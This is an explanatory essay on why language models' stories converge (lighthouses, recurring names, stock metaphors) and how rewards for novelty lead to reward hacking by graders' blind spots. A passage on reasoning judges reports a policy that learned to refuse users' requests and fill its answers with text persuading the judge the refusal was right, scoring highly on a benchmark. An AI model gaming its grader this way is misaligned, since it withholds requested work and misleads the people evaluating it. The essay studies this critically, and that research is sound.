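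However, imitation does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that whether imitation narrows or widens the output depends on the model and the data, and that some models' output starts out more varied than the texts they are learning to imitate.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model for 5,000 stories each, using five prompts with no further detail, such as "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse". More than half the stories had a lighthouse, and 56% of Claude's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The word "lighthouse" appears in 0.09%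 of 272,600 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum.

All four models favoured lighthouses, but they favoured different names. "Elias" appeared about 10,750 times per million words in Gemini's stories and nine in Claude's. GPT-5.4-Mini favoured "Mara" and OLMo favoured "Elara". This may be because no name is much better than another, so small differences in each company's data or grader give one an advantage, which training then magnifies.

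Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of these words in the public training data of OLMo 3. The words were rare in its web text and in published novels. They were also uncommon in the data for later training stages, where about 3,000 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the demonstrations to 8.0% in the preferred stories used for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

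The paper's abstract links the words to preference data that all current models have probably used. But Hamilton and Mimno examined only OLMo's data, and most of the stories with these words were in the demonstrations, because that set is much larger. They conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain why the words dominate.

The formula for the best policy shows how a rare type of story can become the most common. Going from 3.8% of stories to 88.3% multiplies the odds by about 190. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.53 would produce this increase, and that gap corresponds to people preferring such stories 63% of the time. This is only an illustration, since 88.3% is an average over four models and nobody has reported how often OLMo wrote such stories before preference training.

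Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred stories in the DPO data, so a more direct test would compare them with the rejected ones. If "lighthouse" appears just as often in the rejected stories, the pairs don't clearly train the policy to favour it. The researchers suggest another possibility, that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters. Many of the stories in OLMo's data contain one or the other, so a gentle story about a lighthouse keeper may be preferred because it has neither.

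### Plots as well as names

The prompt "Write a story" leaves every choice to the model. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison because it uses more detailed prompts. A language model inferred a premise from each of 10,272 published short stories by people. Five models then each wrote a story from every premise, and the stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about each story, such as how openly it states its moral and how often it jumps in time.

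A classifier using only the 257 questions not about style could tell human stories from machine ones with an F1 score of 93.2%. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of relevant stories found.) The narrator explained the theme in 77% of machine stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of machine stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of human ones. Much of the similarity would therefore remain if Elias were replaced with a less common name.

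The study also found that human stories varied more. On average, they were 22% further from the centre of their group than a model's stories from the centre of theirs. Human stories also ranked higher for rarity, measured by the distance to a story's 25 nearest neighbours, with an average percentile of 0.71 compared with 0.49 for machine stories. But five of every six stories in the collection were by machines, so human stories would have fewer close neighbours even if the two groups varied equally. The 22% difference is better evidence because it measures each story only against its own group.

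The questions may also affect the result, because Russell and colleagues derived them by comparing the human and machine stories. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) examines a related problem, which is that a prompt can determine some of a story's features. For example, five models may all write a funeral simply because the premise calls for one.

### How much similarity is too much?

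*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that individual models repeat themselves, and it made widely known that different companies' models give similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. The paper described the answers as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

One would expect such agreement if companies train on similar web text and then collect ratings from people with similar tastes. Both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $r$ would then be nearly the same across companies, and so would the best policy.

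Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute how *Artificial Hivemind* measured this. That paper treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of only about 0.11. Any two people writing about time would exceed that baseline just by staying on the subject.

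Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% were above 0.8. In the original paper, the share of all same-prompt pairs above 0.8 was two to three times as high. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the reported similarity came from answering the same prompt.

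In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 81% compared time to a river. Only 14% mentioned a weaver, and most of the other comparisons were rarer. The formula produces this pattern of one dominant answer and many uncommon ones when one answer has a modest advantage in score. But the river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time. Without answers from people, nobody can tell how much of the 81% comes from preference training and how much from the language the models learned. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

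### Evidence against homogenization

Ghods, Liu and colleagues found in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* that the gap in diversity between human and model writing can disappear. The paper is a class project that has not been peer reviewed, but its two experiments show how much the result depends on the setup.

In the first experiment, four models answered 100 prompts from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, and the researchers compared their stories with up to ten human replies per prompt. The human stories were more varied in style and further apart in embedding distance. In the second, the models received the first half of each of 100 human stories from another Reddit forum and wrote the rest. The models' texts were as far apart as the human ones and more varied in style. Providing 30% or 70% of each story instead of half made little difference. The researchers concluded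 that models have a "cold-start problem", which even a little context can solve.

That conclusion is too strong, because the second experiment compared stories with 100 different openings. A model could have continued each one in the most predictable way and still produced a varied collection. A better test would compare ten people's continuations of a single opening with ten continuations of it sampled from a model. Ghods and colleagues also caution, in a note on their first page, that their results reflect flaws in similarity metrics more than any general finding. Still, the experiment suggests that a novelist who supplies half a story has less reason to worry about stock elements such as lighthouses than someone who types "Write a story".

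How alike a model's stories seem also depends on the human writing they are compared with. Ten Reddit replies come from ten people, who can read the earlier replies and avoid repeating them, whereas a model writes each sampled story without seeing the others. One person who had to write 1,000 stories without remembering any of them might also return to a favourite setting, so a single author could be the fairer comparison for judging a model's imagination. A crowd is more appropriate for judging the effect on readers, because a few models write for millions of people who would otherwise have read many different authors.

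### Asking for several stories at once

If the prompt matters this much, changing it should recover some diversity. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks the model for several responses and a probability for each. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for five responses to "Write a short story about a bear."

The researchers argue that training makes a model give the most typical answer to any request. If asked for one joke, it gives a stock joke, but if asked for a range of jokes, it gives a varied set. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a range of US states with probabilities, its probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. When asked directly for a state, the model kept answering California and Texas.

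With verbalized sampling, the Tulu model's diversity after DPO was about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's, compared with less than a quarter for direct prompting. People also noticed the difference. They rated pairs of outputs from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

| | One at a time | Simple list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
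| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling, which also asks the model to state each answer's probability, did no better than asking for many answers, although its tests included simple questions with lists of correct answers. Stating probabilities may help more with stories and poems.

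The recovered diversity shows that the tuned model can still write less typical stories, and that training has mainly changed which stories it gives first. It does not show that the extra stories are good. Zhang and colleagues had people rate only diversity, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. In those judgments, the quality of poems fell little overall, but it fell more for smaller models than for larger ones.

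Schaeffer and colleagues also increased diversity by rewording the prompt, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers with a clear central idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers with no single identifiable idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The researchers did not measure the quality of those answers, so they could be richer or just more muddled.

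### What a novelty reward would have to change

Prompts leave the policy's habits in place, so a developer may want to remove the cause during training, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that try to. The simplest idea is to add a bonus for unusual stories to the reward. In the bear example, where conventional stories score 0.5 higher and β is 0.1, the size of the bonus has a dramatic effect:

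| Bonus for an unusual story | Unusual stories after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45% |
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 99% |

A bonus of 0.5 restores the original balance, but the developer would have to know the size of the gap, which differs from prompt to prompt and includes the grader's errors. A bonus 0.1 too high or too low changes the share of unusual stories by about 20 percentage points.

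Even the right bonus would not guarantee variety, because the same exponential applies among the unusual stories. If the grader gives a slightly higher score to the one in which the bear walks home backwards, the policy will write that story again and again, and it will soon be as common as the lighthouse story. To prevent this, the bonus for a story has to shrink as the policy repeats it, so the reward must depend on what else the policy writes. But a page of random words also differs from everything else the policy writes, so it would get the bonus every time.

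## What happens when a model is trained against a grader that favours originality?

In 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong tried to train a language model to write the funniest possible joke. Gwern Branwen's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, a reading list, credits the experiment to a pseudonymous writer called agg. Agg used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge of its jokes. When the results were disappointing, agg rewrote the judge's instructions.

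### Three attempts at the funniest joke

Agg first asked the judge to rate how funny each joke was on a scale from 1 to 5. The policy ended up repeating classic jokes. This would be expected when the reward doesn't measure novelty, because stock jokes are already probable under the starting model and score fairly well for humour.

Agg then gave GPT-4.1 a more detailed rubric, with separate marks for humour and originality. The scores rose, and the policy soon wrote mostly absurdities, often ending with a "bonus joke". GPT-4.1 gave one joke with such an ending, involving a tiny alien spaceship, 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. Agg disagreed with those marks and found the joke with the highest total no funnier.

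For the third attempt, agg went back to a single mark for humour but told the judge to consider originality. The scores rose again, though no joke got more than 9 out of 10. One of the top jokes was about a timeshare in hell, and agg began to suspect that GPT-4.1 overrated jokes in which the devil swindles someone. Agg therefore resumed training from an earlier version of the policy, which produced the winning joke a few hours later. The joke opens with a cat and a laser pointer, moves on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice that form a union, and ends with a LinkedIn message sent by accident.

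The absurd jokes, which nobody had asked for, probably appeared because the judge could reliably penalise a stock joke it had seen before, but could not as reliably tell whether a new joke worked. The policy could then avoid the penalty by moving away from stock jokes in any direction, and random turns are easier to write than witty ones. Length may have made this worse. If the judge gives a little credit for each surprising turn and takes little away for incoherence, adding another turn almost always raises the score.

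### Looking for a better judge

Readers of the experiment suspected that the judge's instructions were at fault, and several tried to improve them. One asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the winning joke and got 6 out of 10. When the same reader told Claude that it would see many jokes, some good and some bad, and that it had to be completely honest, it lowered the score to 3 and accurately complained that the joke was a string of disconnected ideas. When another reader tried this, Claude made the same complaint but still gave the joke 7, so a judge can apparently describe a fault without lowering the score for it.

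Lower marks would not necessarily have helped, because GRPO subtracts the group's average mark. A judge that takes three points off every joke therefore trains the same policy as one that doesn't. The stricter instructions would help only if they lowered the marks of rambling jokes more than those of good ones, and nobody tested that.

Another reader tried to define a joke's structure. Everything before the last sentence had to be setup, and the last sentence had to contain a single realisation that made the joke funny. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a joke to this specification, in which a narrator spends weeks analysing grain and yeast, then realises that he was looking for his family history in a sourdough starter. The reader could not work out what the joke meant. GPT-4o and Claude rated it funnier than the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, and Gemini rated it only slightly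 lower. The joke has the required setup and a sudden turn, but the turn doesn't resolve anything.

The most informative variation rewarded the *least* funny joke instead. Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning, used as the policy, produced a question about a coffee bean followed by a long run of meaningless characters. o4-mini gave it 10 out of 10 for being unfunny. The output also included a note saying it was universally regarded as one of the least funny jokes, which may have raised the score. Still, the example suggests that LLM judges can recognise plain gibberish as bad. The rambling cat joke got a high mark because its sentences are all grammatical and look like parts of a joke.

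*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes a second informal run, a loose reproduction of an earlier experiment (probably agg's), which produced quite different jokes. It trained a model to write jokes about a given topic in under 280 characters, with a reward that multiplied a score for humour by a score for relevance. The length limit leaves no room for bonus jokes, and multiplying the scores gives an off-topic joke almost no reward, so training on a judge's sense of humour does not inevitably produce absurdity. Another approach is to use a grader trained on people's choices, as Lange (2026) does for cartoon captions and humorous headlines in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*.

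In agg's experiment, the judge's scores rose steadily while the people reading the jokes saw no improvement. The experiment cannot show how often this happens, or that the originality criterion caused it. Each run was short, there was one judge, and the evidence that the jokes were bad is that agg and a few commenters did not find them funny. Nobody ran the same rubric twice or asked a panel of strangers to rate jokes from the beginning and end of training. Agg also chose which version of the policy to continue from.

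### Nonsense in a literary style

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, tested more systematically whether LLM judges overrate nonsense. His research had not yet been peer reviewed when AFP reported on it in March 2026, in an article The Star published as *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*.

He began with three deliberately flat sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate each version's literary quality out of 10, and repeated the tests many times. One of the most extreme versions had a line beginning "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", and the models rated it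 highly. They consistently gave nonsense higher marks than the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on.

Heilig also found that adding nonsense to arguments could push the models' verdicts in either direction. The effect is therefore not confined to fiction, although its direction is much less predictable for arguments.

The result is less surprising than it first appears, because the nonsense was compared with a flat text. A human reader might also give three dull sentences a low mark for literary quality, and would have some reason to give the nonsense credit for effort. A more demanding test would compare the nonsense with good prose of the same length and ask people to rate both. The flat comparison is still relevant to training, because a policy often starts with plain, competent sentences. If replacing them with nonsense raises the score, the training algorithm will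 reinforce the replacement.

Heilig argues from his results that a taste for nonsense could pass from one generation of models to the next, because developers increasingly use models to judge other models' work. He also argues that training on such ratings has shaped GPT-5's prose. The first claim is plausible, and the effect did persist from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but the models could also share the bias because they learned from similar text or human ratings. To separate these explanations, someone would have to know which graders OpenAI used and train comparable models with and without them. Heilig measured how models judge writing, and he inferred from this how GPT-5 learned to write.

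Retesting the models is also difficult. Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them, but the phrases could also have entered the training data through his publications. Either way, a low mark for a published phrase would no longer show that the general bias had gone.

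### Pseudo-profound statements

The bias is older than GPT-5. In 2015, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 198 people to rate the profundity of statements that are grammatical and sound deep but mean nothing. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues asked GPT-4 and several smaller models to rate such statements, including "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the 30 statements an average of 2.56, while GPT-4 gave them 3.70.

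Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made no significant difference. Showing it one or three examples of how to rate such statements significantly lowered its ratings of them, to about the human level, without lowering its ratings of ordinary or motivational statements. The smaller models improved much less. Herrera-Berg and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and found that the one trained with RLHF rated every kind of statement higher. They treat this as a hint that preference training adds to the bias, and a comparison of one pair of models can't support much more than that.

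However, the gap between 3.70 and 2.56 overstates the problem for training. GPT-4 overrated mundane and motivational statements by a similar amount, and raising all scores equally makes no difference under GRPO. Most of the smaller models overrated nonsense more than other statements, or overrated only nonsense, which would affect training.

People and models both rated motivational statements as the most profound, pseudo-profound ones next, and mundane ones as the least. This order matters more than how high the ratings were. A policy trained on *human* ratings of profundity would therefore also get a higher reward by replacing a mundane sentence with a meaningless one that sounds deep.

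This supports a reply to Heilig by Henry Shevlin, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The Star reports that Shevlin accepted that the nonsense can short-circuit a model's judgement but was not convinced that people are very different, since almost every form of reasoning has blind spots. He also warned that processes with little human oversight, such as journals' use of language models to review submissions, are "ripe for exploitation". Both points can be true, because a critic with a weakness for obscure prose reads a limited number of manuscripts, by authors who do not know about the weakness. A grader in training may score more than a million texts, and after every batch the algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well.

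### Ornament as a target

Heilig's test sentences are full of features common in ambitious prose, such as rare words, mythological references and abstract nouns paired with physical verbs. A model can produce these more easily than a good story, so they are convenient targets for reward hacking.

Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* discusses an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist about the fiction of DeepSeek's R1 model. Nostalgebraist complained that R1 crams its stories with "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for flashy, attention-grabbing turns of phrase. The examples also come from an experimental OpenAI model trained specifically to write fiction. One example, which a reader might enjoy once, refers to "protagonists cut from whole cloth, emotions dyed and draped over sentences". The examples don't prove that a grader caused the habit, since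 a model could also pick it up by imitating a certain kind of literary prose, but a grader with Heilig's bias would encourage it.

A grader could learn to overrate ornament even from the choices of sensible readers. Suppose that, between otherwise similar human stories, the one with one additional striking metaphor wins 60% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry grader fits this with a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 per metaphor. If it adds the same amount for every metaphor, a story with ten more than its rival gets an extra 4.1 points, and the grader predicts that 98% of readers will prefer it. Real readers might find that many metaphors tiring. If no training comparison had a gap that large, nothing in the data would have corrected the prediction, and the grader could still score well on a test set of ordinary stories.

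Human writers who take the trouble to find a striking metaphor usually take care over the rest of the story too, so a grader that counts metaphors partly detects skill. The policy can produce the metaphor without the same care. At the end of the bear story, it could write that the bear's sorrow "tasted of unlit lighthouses". The same phrase could describe the sorrow of a widow or a retired man, so the reader probably learns nothing about the bear from it.

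### The best of a hundred strange stories

A reward for originality is especially vulnerable to reward hacking because unusual texts are unlike most of the grader's training data. The grader's errors are therefore likely to be largest on the texts that the reward encourages.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a policy can write conventional or strange stories, and the true quality of each kind follows a bell curve. The grader's score is the true quality plus a random error, which is small for conventional stories and large for strange ones.

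| | Average quality | Spread of quality (standard deviation) | Size of grader's error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional stories | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strange stories | −2 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the strange stories are bad, and the grader correctly rates them lower on average. When it compares a random strange story with a random conventional one, it ranks the conventional one higher 79% of the time.

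Now suppose the policy writes 100 stories of each kind and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Because variances add, the standard deviation of the scores is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, for conventional stories and √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, for strange ones. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The top conventional story therefore scores an average of 2.51 × 1.12, or 2.8, and the top strange one an average of −2 + 2.51 × 2.24, or 3.6, so the developer would usually keep a strange story.

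To find out how good the winner is, one has to divide its high score between quality and luck. The expected quality of a story with score $s$ is

$$E[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average for that kind of story, $\sigma_q$ is the spread of quality and $\sigma_e$ is the size of the error. For conventional stories the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so most of a high score reflects quality. For strange stories it is 1/5. The top strange story scores 5.6 points above its average, but only 1.1 of those points are quality and the other 4.5 are error. Its expected quality is −0.9, compared with 2.2 for the conventional story that it beat.

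The result depends on how hard the developer searches:

| Stories of each kind | Top conventional score | Top strange score | Expected quality, conventional | Expected quality, strange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 | −0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 | −0.6 |

On average, the best strange story outscores the best conventional one only when there are more than about 17 stories of each kind. If the developer adds one point to every strange story's score to reward originality, four of each kind are enough.

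The grader in this example doesn't favour strange stories. Its scores are as likely to be too low as too high, and it would score fairly well on a benchmark. The strange story wins because selection favours stories that the grader overrates, and the grader's errors are larger on strange stories. Real graders are probably worse, because many of their errors are systematic, like the bias toward twist endings in an earlier example.

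A developer who avoids strange stories altogether also loses some good ones. The best of the 100 strange stories would have a true quality of about 0.5, and one strange story in 44 is better than the average conventional one. This grader can hardly identify them, but a more accurate one could, which is why training graders on unusual texts, good and bad, matters more for originality than for most qualities.

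### When more training makes stories worse

Training a policy has a similar effect to choosing the best of many drafts. Under the formula for the best policy in the previous section, training multiplies each story's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the scores of one kind of story follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the total probability of that kind is multiplied by

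$$e^{\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2}$$

before rescaling. The second term rewards spread, and it makes no difference whether the spread comes from the stories or from the grader's mistakes. As β falls, this term grows faster than the first, so uncertainty about a kind of story eventually outweighs a low average score.

Suppose that 1% of the starting model's stories are strange and the rest are conventional, with the same numbers as before:

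| β | Strange stories | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 89% | 9.7 | 0.7 |

Up to a point, a weaker penalty improves both the score and the stories. Then the strange stories take over, and quality falls by half while the score more than doubles. (At still lower values of β, quality would start to rise again, because a bell curve always contains a few better strange stories. A real policy would run out of them.)

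Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured real curves of this shape at OpenAI in 2022, in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. Asking people to grade policies throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" instead. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, optimised policies against the small models, and used the large one to check the results. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

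They described the gold score with two formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at the start, and β how quickly the grader's mistakes reduce that improvement. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, and the two methods have separate values of α and β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of $n$ gives the highest gold score at $d$ = 2, which corresponds to about 150 drafts, and all of the gain is gone by $d$ = 4. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak but did not prevent the decline.

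The bell-curve example suggests one reason for the decline. If the grader's errors had the same spread for every story, choosing a higher-scoring story would always raise expected quality, though by less than the increase in score. Quality falls when the policy moves towards stories on which the grader's errors are larger. An originality bonus pushes the policy towards such stories from the start, so quality would probably peak sooner. Gao and colleagues did not test this, since their experiments had no reward for originality.

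### Do reasoning judges prevent it?

The OpenAI experiments used reward models that return only a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer graders, including some that reason in writing before scoring. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which marked answers from 0 to 9. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its marks, trained three small policies against those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b mark the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The prompts were general requests to an assistant. Originality was not part of the reward, and the marking instructions emphasised following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

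The judges that did not reason reproduced the older pattern. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell sharply. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Neither did a KL penalty or rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt, although the rubrics made the judge more accurate.

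Looking only at their scores, policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to avoid reward hacking. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly.

Liu and colleagues then read the answers. The policy built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had learned to decline users' requests and fill the rest of its output with text to persuade a judge that declining was correct. It did this consistently across 100 outputs. The judge's instructions already included rules against manipulation, because earlier versions of the policies had behaved similarly. The researchers rewrote the instructions several more times, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the answers high marks.

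The same policy, a small model that had learned to avoid writing, also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 89.6% on creative writing, which placed it among the best models available at the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%, DeepSeek-R1 89.2%, Gemini 2.5 85.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.5%.

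The judges' accuracy before training gave little warning of any of this. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b, using a statistic on which 100 is perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' marks from gpt-oss-120b by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
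| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | rose |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results. Only one had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its marks. The researchers conclude that access to this reasoning is essential, and suggest that detailed supervision may be better than supervision of the final mark alone. The rising curves could also mean that the judges shared their mistakes. A judge that copies another model's reasoning may also copy its errors, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge would also exploit the large one. A judge that developed its own reasoning would make different errors, and a policy that exploited them would not gain with other judges.

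The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter versions of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, averaging 43 and 200 tokens instead of 982. Policies trained with the 43-token judge reached high scores from it sooner, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell further. The 200-token judge produced better policies, but on average they did not match those trained with the 982-token judge.

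Comparing outputs instead of scoring them one at a time did not help, although a reader of agg's joke experiment had suggested it as a more reliable signal. Liu and colleagues trained a judge to choose the better of two answers and rewarded each answer according to the share of its group that it beat. The Llama policy again learned to manipulate the judge, by different means. It scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark and 86.2% on a set of difficult general prompts, where the earlier policy had scored 39.1%. Training this way took about six times as long on the same hardware.

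These results are limited evidence about fiction. The two policies built on Qwen models did much worse than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, so the strategy does not appear every time. The exploit carried over from gpt-oss-120b to GPT-4.1, but both are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses that other companies' judges lack. Both are also older models, and a newer judge might detect the exploit.

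The trick is also unusually easy for a person to notice, since a reader who asked for a story can see at once that there isn't one. The rambling jokes and Heilig's sentences are harder to catch because they are attempts at the requested kind of writing, and a hurried reader might accept them. A developer who samples a few stories during training would find Liu and colleagues' failure within minutes, but could miss a gradual increase in ornament for much longer, especially if the score and the benchmark results were both improving.

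## How can one objective reward both novelty and quality?

A reward for originality has to combine a measure of novelty with the grader's score for quality. A developer can add the two, multiply them, or set a minimum quality and reward novelty only in texts that reach it. Suppose a policy writes three endings to the bear story, and both measures run from 0 to 1. With a minimum quality of 0.5, the rules give these scores:

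| | Quality | Novelty | Sum | Product | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and conventional | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Original | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The same noise, misjudged | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

If the grader scores quality correctly, the original ending scores highest under every rule, but under the sum, noise scores higher than the polished ending. GRPO compares stories within a group, and a policy seldom writes anything original at the start of training. In a group of polished stories with one noisy one, the sum would therefore give the noisy story the largest advantage.

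A developer could give novelty less weight in the sum. Here, any weight between 0.25 and 0.875 puts the original ending first and the noise last, but the range would differ for other texts. Multiplying the two scores avoids choosing a weight but requires a meaningful zero for quality. If the developer adds 1 to every quality score, the noise scores higher than the original ending, 1.10 to 1.02. A Bradley-Terry grader makes the same predictions after such a shift, so its training does not determine where the zero should be.

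In the last row, the grader mistakenly gives the noise 0.5 for quality. The noise now scores highest under all three rules, by 0.08 under the product, 0.2 under the sum and 0.4 under the threshold. The threshold withstands the largest grading error, since the noise takes the lead once its quality score passes 0.3 under the sum and 0.42 under the product. But once the noise reaches the threshold, its low quality no longer reduces its reward. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would exclude the noise again, but then the slightest underestimate would also exclude the original ending. None of the rules can correct the grader's mistake, because they all use its score as given.

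### Varied or original?

An ending's novelty depends on what it is compared with, which the example leaves open. Most of the methods below compare a story with other answers to the same prompt, so they reward diversity. Originality also depends on how the story differs from existing writing, which is much harder to search.

Diversity across a policy's outputs doesn't guarantee originality, or the reverse. A policy that retells Cinderella, Bluebeard and Rapunzel in turn is diverse but unoriginal, because its plots are centuries old. A policy that always writes about a bear walking home backwards lacks diversity, even though its first reader may find the story original.

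### Learning more from rare winners

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, adapted DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on ranked pairs. For a winning story $y_w$ and a losing story $y_l$, their loss is

$$-\,\delta_w \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

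where σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as a story's score, so without $\delta_w$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The added factor is the winner's *deviation*, which is its average embedding distance from the other stories for the same prompt. The researchers rescale the deviations so that the lowest for each prompt is 0 and the average is 1.

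Suppose four bear stories have average distances of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. Subtracting 0.20 and multiplying by 10 gives weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. A pair won by the most unusual story then counts 2.5 times as much as it would without weighting, and a pair won by the most typical story has no effect.

The weight cannot change which of two stories is preferred. The stories and upvotes come from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, so an incoherent story gets extra weight only if readers preferred it to another. No grader scores the policy's own stories during training, so the policy cannot learn to produce noise that a grader overrates.

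Chung and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then sampled four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model trained on upvotes scored the best Llama version's stories only slightly below GPT-4o's, even when GPT-4o was told to make each story different from the last. The Llama version's stories were almost as far apart in embedding distance as the human-written ones. But the researchers used the same embedding model to weight the training pairs and to measure this distance, so the test partly measures what the model was trained to do.

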